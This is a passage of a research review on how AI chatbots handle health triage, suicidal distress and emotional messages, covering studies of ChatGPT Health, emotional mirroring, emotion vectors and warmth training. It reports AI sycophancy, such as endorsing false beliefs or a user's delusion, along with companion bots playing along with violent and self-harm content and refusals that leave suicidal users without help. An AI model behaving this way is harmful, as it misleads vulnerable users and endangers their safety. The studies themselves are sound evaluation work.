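In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without such a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but the raw counts give only about 4.5. The statistical model compares each vignette with itself, which produces a larger ratio when the advice shifts easily for some vignettes and hardly ever for others. The increase of 10 percentage points better shows how often a remark made a difference.

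Ramaswamy and colleagues summarize the remarks as friends and family minimizing the symptoms, but some remarks were false alarms, in which the friend or relative was too worried. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Eight shifts happened without any remark, so between 13 and 21 of the other 32 were towards less urgent care. A system that leaned towards whatever the friend or relative thought could produce this mixture, so the totals do not show that reassurance influenced ChatGPT Health more than alarm did.

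Most of these shifts were also small. In 30 of the 32, the new advice was still within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

Even a listener who weighed the friend's opinion correctly would change their advice mainly in borderline cases. Suppose friends say "it's nothing" about 60% of serious illnesses and 80% of minor ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.75. If the threshold for urgent care is a 20% chance of serious illness, the remark changes the decision when it lowers that chance from 22% to about 17%, but not when it lowers it from 60% to about 53%. But the researchers added the remarks to mild and serious cases alike, as with the rewritten messages, so the correct response was to ignore them.

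In clear cases, the remarks did not make undertriage significantly more common. The researchers tested for no other effect in those cases, so they would have missed a false alarm that made the advice too urgent.

Claude Opus 4.6 did change its advice in clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the ChatGPT Health study, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on all 16 variations of two emergency vignettes from that study. Claude Opus 4.6 sent a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to the emergency department in 8 of 8 variations without a remark playing down the symptoms, but in only 1 of 8 with one. For a patient with a worsening asthma attack, it did so in 5 of 8 without a remark and 2 of 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every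 time. Two vignettes are too few to rank the models, but a drop from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be chance.

### When the user says it's nothing

Neither study tested users who play down their own symptoms. A user who writes "it's probably nothing" is giving their own view and, unlike a friend, can feel the pain. When a user writes "my friend says it's nothing", they may not agree, and may even be asking because they doubt the friend's opinion.

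A user's own view could therefore be better evidence than a friend's. In Copenhagen, callers who rated their worry as low had a lower risk of admission. But the user's view could also be worse evidence, if the user says "probably nothing" about everything. An assistant that has learned to disregard friends' opinions might still be too easily reassured by the user.

People who understate their symptoms may also leave out facts. A patient with asthma may write "a bit wheezy" and not mention that the inhaler has stopped working. The vignettes included such facts in every variation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the vignettes gave durations and numbers of inhaler uses more precisely than real patients do. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better when people leave symptoms out. That is plausible, but in a real conversation a chatbot can ask about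 missing facts, which the test did not allow.

The closest evidence on users' own wording comes from the experiments that rewrote messages in uncertain language. Hedging led models to recommend too much care for one patient and too little for another. A direct test would keep the symptoms the same and compare three versions of each message: one with no opinion, one in which a friend says "it's nothing" and one in which the user says it.

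### Half of the emergencies

The ChatGPT Health study is best known for finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 responses to four vignettes covering only two scenarios, the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 were about the asthma attack.

The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health undertriaged none of them in 128 responses. Combining both sets gives an undertriage rate of 17%, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. In one explanation for the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign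 of poor ventilation, but it also treated the fact that he was "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring.

As well as underestimating some illnesses, ChatGPT Health overtriaged 65% of the clear cases that needed only monitoring at home, usually by suggesting a routine appointment. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department. Both kinds of error moved its advice towards the middle of the scale. It overtriaged 95% of these mild cases when no test results were given, and 34% when normal results were included.

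### What the reply tested

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first. ChatGPT Health also had to explain its choice in at most 150 words and state how confident it was.

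Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much these conditions matter. In their first experiment, five models assessed 17 new scenarios. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under exam-like conditions and 70.1% when they could reply normally to messages written in a patient's style. The format had its largest effect on an asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

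The first version of the reply, from March 2026, contained only this experiment and attributed the problem to the format rather than the models' capability. The researchers have since softened that conclusion because a second experiment gave a different result. In that experiment, they gave six models the original 60 vignettes in four formats, using the version where the patient is a white man, no one else gives an opinion, and he has no trouble getting care.

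| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the acceptable range | Undertriage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, the models undertriaged the emergencies more often when they could write freely, but every free-text answer that counted as undertriage fell only one level short. In the two cases without test results, the advice was typically to be seen the same day. For the ketoacidosis, it also included checking blood sugar and ketones, and going to the emergency department if these were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges, assigning each free-text answer to one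 of the four levels. They usually put this advice under "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model did not yet have.

Such advice could be safe if the patient checks and reports back. It would be less safe for people who play down their symptoms, because they may not check, or may decide that a high reading is probably a mistake. Neither study followed the conversation beyond the first reply.

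The replication also raises doubts about the answers treated as correct, because a physician who reviewed some of the models' responses did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. But this was one physician's opinion, and the three who set the original answers had agreed closely with one another.

The reply gives good reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which AI systems miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health was safe, because the researchers could not use the product in their region and tested other models through APIs instead. They also concede that each format produced a new answer, so a change in the score could reflect different advice as well as different scoring.

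The reply does not undermine the result for borderline cases. ChatGPT Health answered in the same format whether or not the message contained a friend's remark, so the format alone cannot explain why the advice shifted more often when the remark was included. The format may have made the effect look larger, because when a model has to choose a letter, a slight change in its assessment can move the answer by a whole level of urgency. The reply also did not test whether race or sex affected ChatGPT Health's advice, or when crisis warnings appeared.

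### No clear effect of race or sex

ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 17.0% of its responses for Black patients and 14.3% of those for white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between women and men. But because undertriage was rare, the study cannot rule out a bias large enough to matter. The results for race are compatible with an undertriage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher.

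In the ketoacidosis case with blood results, ChatGPT Health undertriaged the white patient in 1 of 8 responses and the Black patient in 4 of 8. But if race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 28% of the time.

The main tests also examined each change separately, so they could not show, for example, whether playing down symptoms lowered the urgency of ChatGPT Health's advice more for a woman than for a man. That kind of bias is the most relevant to patients whose clinicians discount their pain.

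In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for prospective studies of AI triage tools used with real patients and found four. All four tested older systems based on fixed rules rather than language models, and none compared triage accuracy between demographic groups.

### The crisis banner

When ChatGPT Health detects a possible suicide risk, it can show a banner that says help is available and links to 988, the American crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with seven scenarios about patients with suicidal thoughts, each written with and without medical findings, for a total of 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only 4 of them, and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10.

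In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the patient's own account and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. Normal blood results are almost no help in judging whether a person is in danger of suicide. The researchers do not know why adding them made the banner disappear. The extra medical text may have made the message look like a routine question about test results.

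The banner also seemed to appear less often when the risk was higher. In three of the scenarios, the patient had thought of a specific method, which clinicians generally treat as a sign of greater danger. The banner appeared for 1 of the 6 vignettes based on these scenarios and for 3 of the other 8. Gizmodo quoted Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, as calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

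The evidence for this inversion is weaker than the evidence that the banner is unreliable. If four banners were distributed at random among 14 vignettes, a particular group of six would get at most one about 41% of the time. But chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 16 out of 16 to none.

Stated fear did not reliably produce the banner either. A 22-year-old who was frightened by a first thought of self-harm, and who had thought of a method, got no banner. Of the vignettes in which the patient had thought of a method, only one had a banner.

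In the scenario where blood results made the crisis banner disappear, ChatGPT Health still advised the patient every time to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. But a person in crisis may need to talk to someone that night, and a link to a crisis line makes that easier.

Showing the banner in all of these cases would also do little harm. The threshold formula sets a low bar when that is true of a false alarm and a miss could be fatal. People would learn to ignore a banner that appeared on every sad message, but all 14 of these vignettes described suicidal thoughts. A well-designed warning would have appeared for all of them, with no need to judge which patient was in more danger.

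The accuracy of the banner's information matters too. According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most of the 29 chatbots in one test offered emergency resources when a user seemed at risk of suicide, but they often could not give accurate information about those resources.

Testing a model through its programming interface may not reveal how the consumer product behaves. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* notes that apps may add their own filters and crisis messages. Even excellent advice about suicidal thoughts from the models in the reply may therefore not be evidence of how ChatGPT Health's banner works.

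### Indirect statements of suicidal distress

The patients in those scenarios mostly stated their suicidal thoughts openly, but many people do not. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) separates explicit statements of suicidal intent from implicit ones, such as "The world would be better off without me." A person can write such a sentence calmly, so a system that looks for strong emotion or particular words may miss it.

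Models can also detect danger and still respond badly. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle mental health crises, found that models often gave neutral, factual answers to indirect, ambiguous and information-seeking messages. They made little attempt to find out whether the user was at risk, even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. The voice agents that detected a caller's distress but carried out the routine request anyway had a similar problem.

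Failure to notice suicide risk may not be the main reason models give unsafe replies. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three collections of messages about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Telling a model that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made it more willing to engage with the user, but did not reliably make its reply less risky and may sometimes have made it riskier. Giving the model a response protocol developed by clinicians consistently made replies less risky.

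The protocol also made models refuse less often. Refusing can be dangerous because it leaves someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts without help. Goel and colleagues examined the internal workings of six of the models and found signs that the models refused these disclosures through the same mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. Suppressing that mechanism made models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer, so a model has to be able to give a suicidal user the right help as well as recognize when to give it.

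Chatbots also have trouble estimating how much danger someone is in. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of four studies, concludes that they do reasonably well when the risk is very low or very high and poorly in between, with errors in both directions. But in one of those studies, which compared chatbots with mental health clinicians on cases of military veterans, the chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. ChatGPT Health similarly tends to give advice from the middle of the scale. The chatbots in the veterans study, which included GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

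An assistant can ask when it is unsure what a flat or indirect message means. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used a language model to assess how much support people needed, based on what they wrote about themselves. People often do not mention suicidal thoughts unless asked, and adding a direct question about them made the assessment more accurate. Part of the gain may be artificial, because the therapists who provided the comparison ratings had considered suicide risk just before making them. The study also cites reviews that found asking about suicide does not appear to bring on suicidal thoughts, so an assistant need not avoid the question for fear of causing harm.

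### Older people and their relatives

Older people may be especially likely to express distress indirectly. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) that depression in later life may appear as tiredness, poor sleep or bodily complaints rather than sadness. An older person at risk of suicide may talk about being a burden, stop treatment or start putting their affairs in order. Relatives and doctors can mistake these signs for an understandable reaction to ageing, illness or bereavement.

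The researchers wrote 90 questions from older people and their caregivers, including 30 that described emergencies, and put them to three chatbots. Psychiatrists judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

| Result on the 30 emergency questions | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | Gemini (3.5 Flash) | Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
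| Clinically acceptable answer | 63.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Answer with all five recommended crisis steps | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |

The most common serious error was failing to recognize a suicide risk or to treat it as urgent enough. Even when the chatbots recognized an emergency, they often left out practical steps, such as making sure the person was not alone.

These results cannot show how much of the problem comes from indirect wording, because Xiao and colleagues did not compare direct and indirect versions of the same question. Some of the emergencies also involved psychosis or severe self-neglect, which are hard to assess for other reasons. Researchers could test this better by describing the same danger in words typical of an older person and in words typical of a younger one, then checking whether the advice changes. They could do the same for men, whom much of the pain literature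 describes as reluctant to complain.

Relatives can correct an older person's understatement. For example, a daughter may notice that her father has stopped eating while he insists he is fine. For the 14 emergency questions from caregivers, ChatGPT recommended immediate help 13 times, Gemini 12 times and Doubao 10 times. So developers should not teach an assistant to ignore what other people say in order to prevent anchoring. The daughter's account adds a fact that her father left out, while "My friend said it's nothing" adds only an opinion. An assistant should give more weight to what other people have seen than to how worried or relaxed they are about it.

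### Changes to ChatGPT since the test

OpenAI has changed the product and the models behind it since January. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice subtle signs of suicide risk, including signs that build up over a conversation. ChatGPT can also keep short notes on serious safety concerns for a limited time and use them in later conversations. This could help with users who understate their distress, since several mild remarks together may reveal more than any one of them.

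OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The announcement does not mention the crisis banner.

A month later, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. Physicians who reviewed its answers found that it missed warning signs or failed to refer people to care less often than both older models and physicians who wrote their own answers.

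ChatGPT Health has changed since Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it. At the time, it ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and was available to a limited group of people, who had to visit a separate part of ChatGPT to use it fully. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of these users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI opened Health to adults across the United States and let them use their connected medical information in any conversation, with newer models.

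The January figures therefore do not describe what users get today. But none of the three announcements reports retesting the study's vignettes, so they do not show whether a friend's reassurance still changes the advice or whether normal blood results still make the banner disappear. The late-life depression study tested GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI says recognizes urgent cases better, and found that the model undertriaged 5 of the 30 emergencies.

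## Chatbots that mirror a user's mood

A user's mood can affect both how a chatbot sounds and what it recommends. Emotional mirroring happens when a chatbot's reply takes on the mood of the user's message, such as when it responds to an excited message with excitement. Mirroring is different from recognizing an emotion, acknowledging it, or agreeing with the belief behind it, though a single reply can do all four.

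Suppose a user writes, "My sister hasn't answered my texts for THREE DAYS. She's punishing me and I'm furious!!" The assistant could give the same advice and ask the same question in four ways:

| What the reply does | Reply |
|---|---|
| Recognizes the anger | It may be better not to text her again tonight. Has she gone quiet like this before? |
| Acknowledges the anger | Three days is a long time to wait, and I can see you're angry. It may be better not to text her again tonight. Has she gone quiet like this before? |
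| Mirrors the anger | THREE DAYS?! Do NOT text her again tonight! Has she EVER gone quiet like this before?! |
| Agrees with the belief | She's punishing you. It may be better not to text her again tonight. Has she gone quiet like this before? |

The reply that only recognizes the anger never mentions it, but the advice to wait suggests that the assistant has noticed it. In the reply that agrees, the assistant accepts that the sister is punishing the user, which it can't know. Mirroring can imply agreement without stating it, because the outrage in the reply suggests that the sister has done something outrageous.

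Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, sent 54 invented emotional messages to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 162 replies, 89.5% acknowledged or validated what the user had said. This figure combines acknowledging with validating, so it does not show how often a model accepted the user's belief.

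A chatbot can also become more likely to agree with a user whose mood has not changed. For *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people. Claude Sonnet 4's replies to requests for personal advice were sycophantic 71% of the time when it had a person's chat history, compared with 59% when it did not.

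### Companion chatbots on Reddit

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, looked for mirroring in conversations with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance and role-play. They collected 107,033 images that people posted in 2022 and 2023 to Reddit forums about services such as Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 39,554 showed chatbot conversations, which an AI model converted to text with about 90% accuracy. The researchers kept the 17,822 conversations in which the user expressed a strong emotion at least once.

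A second model scored every message from 0 to 1 for joy, sadness, disgust, fear, surprise, anger, love and optimism. A score above 0.5 counted as strong. The researchers paired each user message with the chatbot's next reply and compared the scores.

The chatbot's replies loosely followed the users' emotions. When any of the eight emotions was the strongest in a user's message, it was also the strongest in the reply more often than chance would predict. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match), the association was 0.18, or 0.23 when the user's emotion was strong. A strong emotion in a user's message also raised the chatbot's score for that emotion above its average for the conversation, and raised it more than the scores for other emotions.

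The chatbots mirrored users only partly, expressing slightly less anger and disgust than users did, and slightly more joy, love and optimism. They stayed polite when users swore. When users were sad, the replies became less joyful but more optimistic, which looks more like consolation than mirroring.

The difference in anger may partly reflect how Chu and colleagues chose the conversations. They required a strong emotion from the user but not from the chatbot, which raises the users' averages. That choice can't explain why the chatbots expressed more joy, love and optimism.

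Chu and colleagues use the term "emotional sycophancy" for chatbots that mirror a user's feelings, build on the user's scenario or endorse the user's view of it, even when the subject is violence or self-harm. In their sample, chatbots played along with 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages, and politely refused only 12% of messages about self-harm. These figures are rough, because the model that classified the replies matched human judgements only 61% of the time.

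"Mirroring" covers several behaviours that should be distinguished. A chatbot that continues a violent story is following the user's plot, which doesn't necessarily mean matching the user's mood. A reply such as "You must be furious" may also score high for anger when it only acknowledges the user's anger, so some of the mirroring in these figures is probably acknowledgement.

The screenshots also can't show that the chatbots changed how anyone felt. A user and a chatbot writing a sad scene together will both use sad words, and in role-play the feelings may belong to a character. Nobody measured the users' wellbeing before or after, or compared these chatbots with calmer ones. People may also have posted their most shocking or moving exchanges, and half of the conversations had six messages or fewer.

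The companion forums shared more members with communities associated with addiction and poor coping than forums about human relationships did. But people who are already struggling may seek out companion chatbots, so the overlap is not evidence of harm. Chu and colleagues call for controlled studies that use complete chat histories.

Simulated users avoid some of these problems because researchers control what they say. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used simulated people in distress to test Replika. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and caring, and rarely disapproval or disappointment. A chatbot that is caring whatever the user says may fail to object when it should, though it is not mirroring the user's mood.

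### The same question in three tones

General-purpose assistants may respond to tone differently from companion chatbots. For *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions and put each to GPT-4 once, in March 2025. GPT-4 rarely gave negative answers to the negative versions.

| Version of the question | Negative answers | Neutral answers | Positive answers |
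|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11.5% | 53.8% | 34.6% |
| Neutral | 11.5% | 73.1% | 15.4% |
| Positive | 1.9% | 48.1% | 50.0% |

The paper is inconsistent about how often negative questions got negative answers. Its abstract gives about 14%, which seems to be the figure for all 156 answers, while a sentence in the results gives 14 of 52, or 27%. Both figures are well under half.

Bardol calls the pattern an "emotional rebound", in which GPT-4 compensates for the user's negativity. But the questions hardly express emotion. In the neutral version of one, the user asks whether coffee improves concentration. In the negative version, the user calls that claim "dubious" and invites GPT-4 to agree, which expresses doubt rather than anger or sadness.

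GPT-4 also rated its own answers by whether they took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. A "negative" answer therefore rejects the claim, but its tone could be cheerful. So the study mostly measures agreement with the user's opinion, which is closer to sycophancy than to mirroring. GPT-4 affirmed a claim far more often when the user called it obvious than when the question was neutral, but it did not reject a claim more often when the user called it dubious.

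Bardol reports that tone made little difference to answers on sensitive topics such as justice, drugs and gun control. On a measure where 0 means identical patterns of answers, answers to the positive and negative versions were 0.53 apart on sensitive topics and 1.43 apart on everyday ones. Whatever the tone, GPT-4 said that AI could not fully replace teachers.

However, the paper's own breakdown for sensitive topics contradicts this. In it, 67% of the negative versions got negative answers, compared with 8% of the neutral ones and none of the positive ones, which would be a large effect. The claim about sensitive topics needs a new test, preferably one that asks each question several times to allow for random variation.

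### Matching joy and calming anger

A chatbot can follow a user's mood and still sound calm when the user is angry. Suppose that mood runs from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and that the mood of a reply depends partly on the chatbot's usual cheerfulness and partly on the user:

mood of the reply = 0.3 + 0.3 × mood of the user's message

A joyful message at +0.8 gets a cheerful reply at +0.54, and a furious message at −0.8 gets a nearly neutral reply at +0.06. Both replies have moved 0.24 from a baseline of +0.30 towards the user's mood, but a reader would see the first as mirroring and the second as calm. This could explain why companion chatbots became angrier than usual when users were angry, yet remained less angry than the users.

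A similar pattern appears when people and models write stories together. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, analysed 87 stories that people wrote in turns with one of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models wrote slightly more positively than the people on average, but the mood of their writing correlated with that of the person's last contribution (0.23).

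The formula treats all negative emotions alike, but real models do not. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, 20 messages for each of ten emotions and measured how closely its internal activity matched the user's emotion, both for the message and for the reply. For grateful users, the match was stronger for the reply than for the message. For lonely and sad users, it was slightly weaker for the reply, and for angry and furious users it was much weaker.

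Training that favours comforting replies may be one reason. Bollepally and colleagues also told the model to act as a medical assistant, which may have made it calmer. People often respond similarly, because a friend with good news usually wants others to share the excitement, while matching a friend's rage can make it worse.

### When the assistant causes the intensity

If an assistant mirrors a user's intensity, the user's later messages become weaker evidence of what is wrong, because they are partly reactions to the assistant's tone. The first message doesn't have this problem, since the user writes it before the assistant has said anything.

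Take a headache with a 10% chance of a serious cause. Suppose users write in alarm in 40% of serious cases and 20% of minor ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that each later message would be just as informative if the assistant had no influence on it. (This is generous, because a person's expressive baseline affects all of their messages.)

The assistant answers the first alarmed message in an equally alarmed tone. This alarms half of the users whose second message would otherwise have been calm, so a second alarmed message now comes from 70% of serious cases (40% plus half of the other 60%) and 60% of minor ones. The assistant's second reply sounds even more alarmed and alarms 80% of the users whose third message would otherwise have been calm.

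| Alarmed message | Share of serious cases | Share of minor cases | Likelihood ratio | Correct estimate of a serious cause | Estimate if the assistant ignores its influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 20% | 2 | 18% | 18% |
| Second | 70% | 60% | 1.17 | 21% | 31% |
| Third | 88% | 84% | 1.05 | 21% | 47% |

After three alarmed messages, an assistant that ignored its own influence on the user's tone would estimate the risk at 47%, more than twice the correct figure. That estimate would have been justified if its replies had not affected the user's tone. By mirroring the alarm, the assistant lost most of the evidence that the second and third messages could have provided.

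Soothing replies have the opposite effect. Suppose a comforting reply calms half of the users who would otherwise have stayed alarmed. A calm second message then comes from 80% of serious cases and 90% of minor ones, a ratio of 0.89 instead of 0.75, which makes calmness weaker evidence that a case is minor. An assistant that has just reassured someone should be slower to treat their calmer tone as a good sign. It can rely more on the wording of the first message and ask about facts that the assistant's tone is less likely to change, such as whether the user can bend their neck.

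It is uncertain how much people pick up a chatbot's mood. In Fundal and Bizzoni's stories, people followed the model's mood only weakly (a correlation of 0.09). Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, found no reliable effect in more than 3,000 exchanges in which museum visitors wrote stories with a model. When a second model took the visitors' place, each model followed the other's mood. Both studies involved fiction, though, and someone who is frightened and alone may be more easily influenced than a museum visitor.

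Interviews suggest stronger effects in close relationships with chatbots. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes a feedback loop that intensifies the state a person is in when the relationship begins. The loop helped some people who were trying to recover from emotional hurt, while others who were avoiding human relationships found a comfortable substitute. The chatbots sometimes objected to what users said, but only within limits the users had set. Interviews can't show how these people would have fared without a chatbot.

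### Feeling heard and saying more

The best argument for mirroring is that people who feel heard may say more, which gives the assistant information it needs. A brisk reply to a distressed person might end the conversation before they share the important facts. Chu and colleagues cite research showing that people feel closer when their emotions rise and fall together.

People often feel heard by chatbots. In an experiment from *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally rated AI replies as more supportive than human ones. Believing that a reply came from an AI lowered the ratings, but when every reply was accurately labeled, people felt equally heard by AI and human replies. Even so, people may prefer a human listener, as participants did in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* when given the choice.

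The evidence that people disclose more to a chatbot that mirrors their mood is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized study, people disclosed more to a chatbot with an engaging voice than to one with a neutral voice. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) tested a robot that reacted to the sentiment of what people said. People felt that it listened better, but the main tests found no significant difference in how much they disclosed. A further analysis found small upward trends in disclosure of personal information and feelings, both barely significant.

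None of these experiments compares a reply that mirrors a feeling with one that calmly acknowledges it. People may feel heard because a chatbot has understood them, and it can show that understanding without copying their mood. Copying can also annoy people. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for stress, one participant said, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Others found the chatbot kind.

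*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that people struggling to control their emotions need a reply that acknowledges distress without amplifying it. It warns that reflecting distress faithfully without helping the person make sense of it can make the distress worse. The argument is theoretical, not experimental, but it fits the evidence better than a general case for mirroring does.

### The user's emotion and the reply's emotion inside a model

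To answer anger calmly, a model has to register the user's emotion while preparing a different one for its reply. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do this. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern that researchers can look for when the model processes other text.

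The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's. The emotions active at the end of the user's message had little correlation with those active just before Claude's reply (0.11). The activity just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotion better than the activity at the end of the user's message did (0.87 against 0.59). Because the researchers chose messages where the moods ought to differ, the low correlation shows that Claude can separate the two emotions, but not that it always does.

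One of the eight messages came from a user who had been having sharp chest pains for weeks but was "sure it's nothing to worry about". Claude told the user that it needed to be direct, rather than adopting the casual tone. In another test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and feeling great. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as happy. Claude's internal activity responded to the danger and not only to the user's mood.

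Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's. The same patterns appeared in dialogues between invented characters, so they are not specific to users and assistants.

Other models have similar patterns. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports emotion vectors in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Bollepally and colleagues used the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B to identify which of the ten emotions a text expressed. They were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when they used the words alone. But a model may encode an emotion without using it in its output, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) notes.

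Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened and weakened Claude's emotion vectors to test whether they affect its behavior. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a dated, sealed painting. With the "loving" vector strengthened, it described the paintings as a gift and encouraged the belief. Across their tests, strengthening this vector made Claude more sycophantic, and weakening it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. Strengthening the "calm" vector also increased sycophancy, so an assistant that stays calm with an upset user may still agree with a false belief.

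## Models trained to be warm, and users who say they are sad

Developers usually make a model warmer by training it on caring, friendly replies rather than by strengthening patterns inside it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this training also changes the facts a model gives, and whether it matters if the user is sad. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported nearly the same results under a more strongly worded title.

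### Making the models warmer

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply as if the user's closest friend had written it. They told it to show empathy, validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance, but to keep every fact. They compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals to check that it had done so.

They then took five finished models (Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o) and fine-tuned them, training them a little further on the warm replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured how much more probable each reply was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

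Both versions of each model answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Sometimes the user also expressed a feeling, a false belief or both. For a simple question, the four forms look roughly like this:

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain | What is the capital of France? |
| Sad | I'm feeling down about everything lately. I was talking to some friends about this yesterday. What is the capital of France? |
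| False belief | I was talking to some friends about this yesterday. What is the capital of France? I told them I think the answer is London. |
| Sad, with a false belief | I'm feeling down about everything lately. I was talking to some friends about this yesterday. What is the capital of France? I told them I think the answer is London. |

In other forms the user was happy or angry, felt close to the model, admired it, or said how much depended on the answer. GPT-4o marked a reply as correct if any part contained the right answer, so a model did not lose marks for adding words of comfort.

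### More errors, especially for sad users

Warmth training raised the error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories (5.2 in the preprint) and 4.9 for general knowledge. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin, the warm Mistral-Small replied that many people believe he escaped to Argentina. The warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war without American involvement, then added that the United States played a significant role in it.

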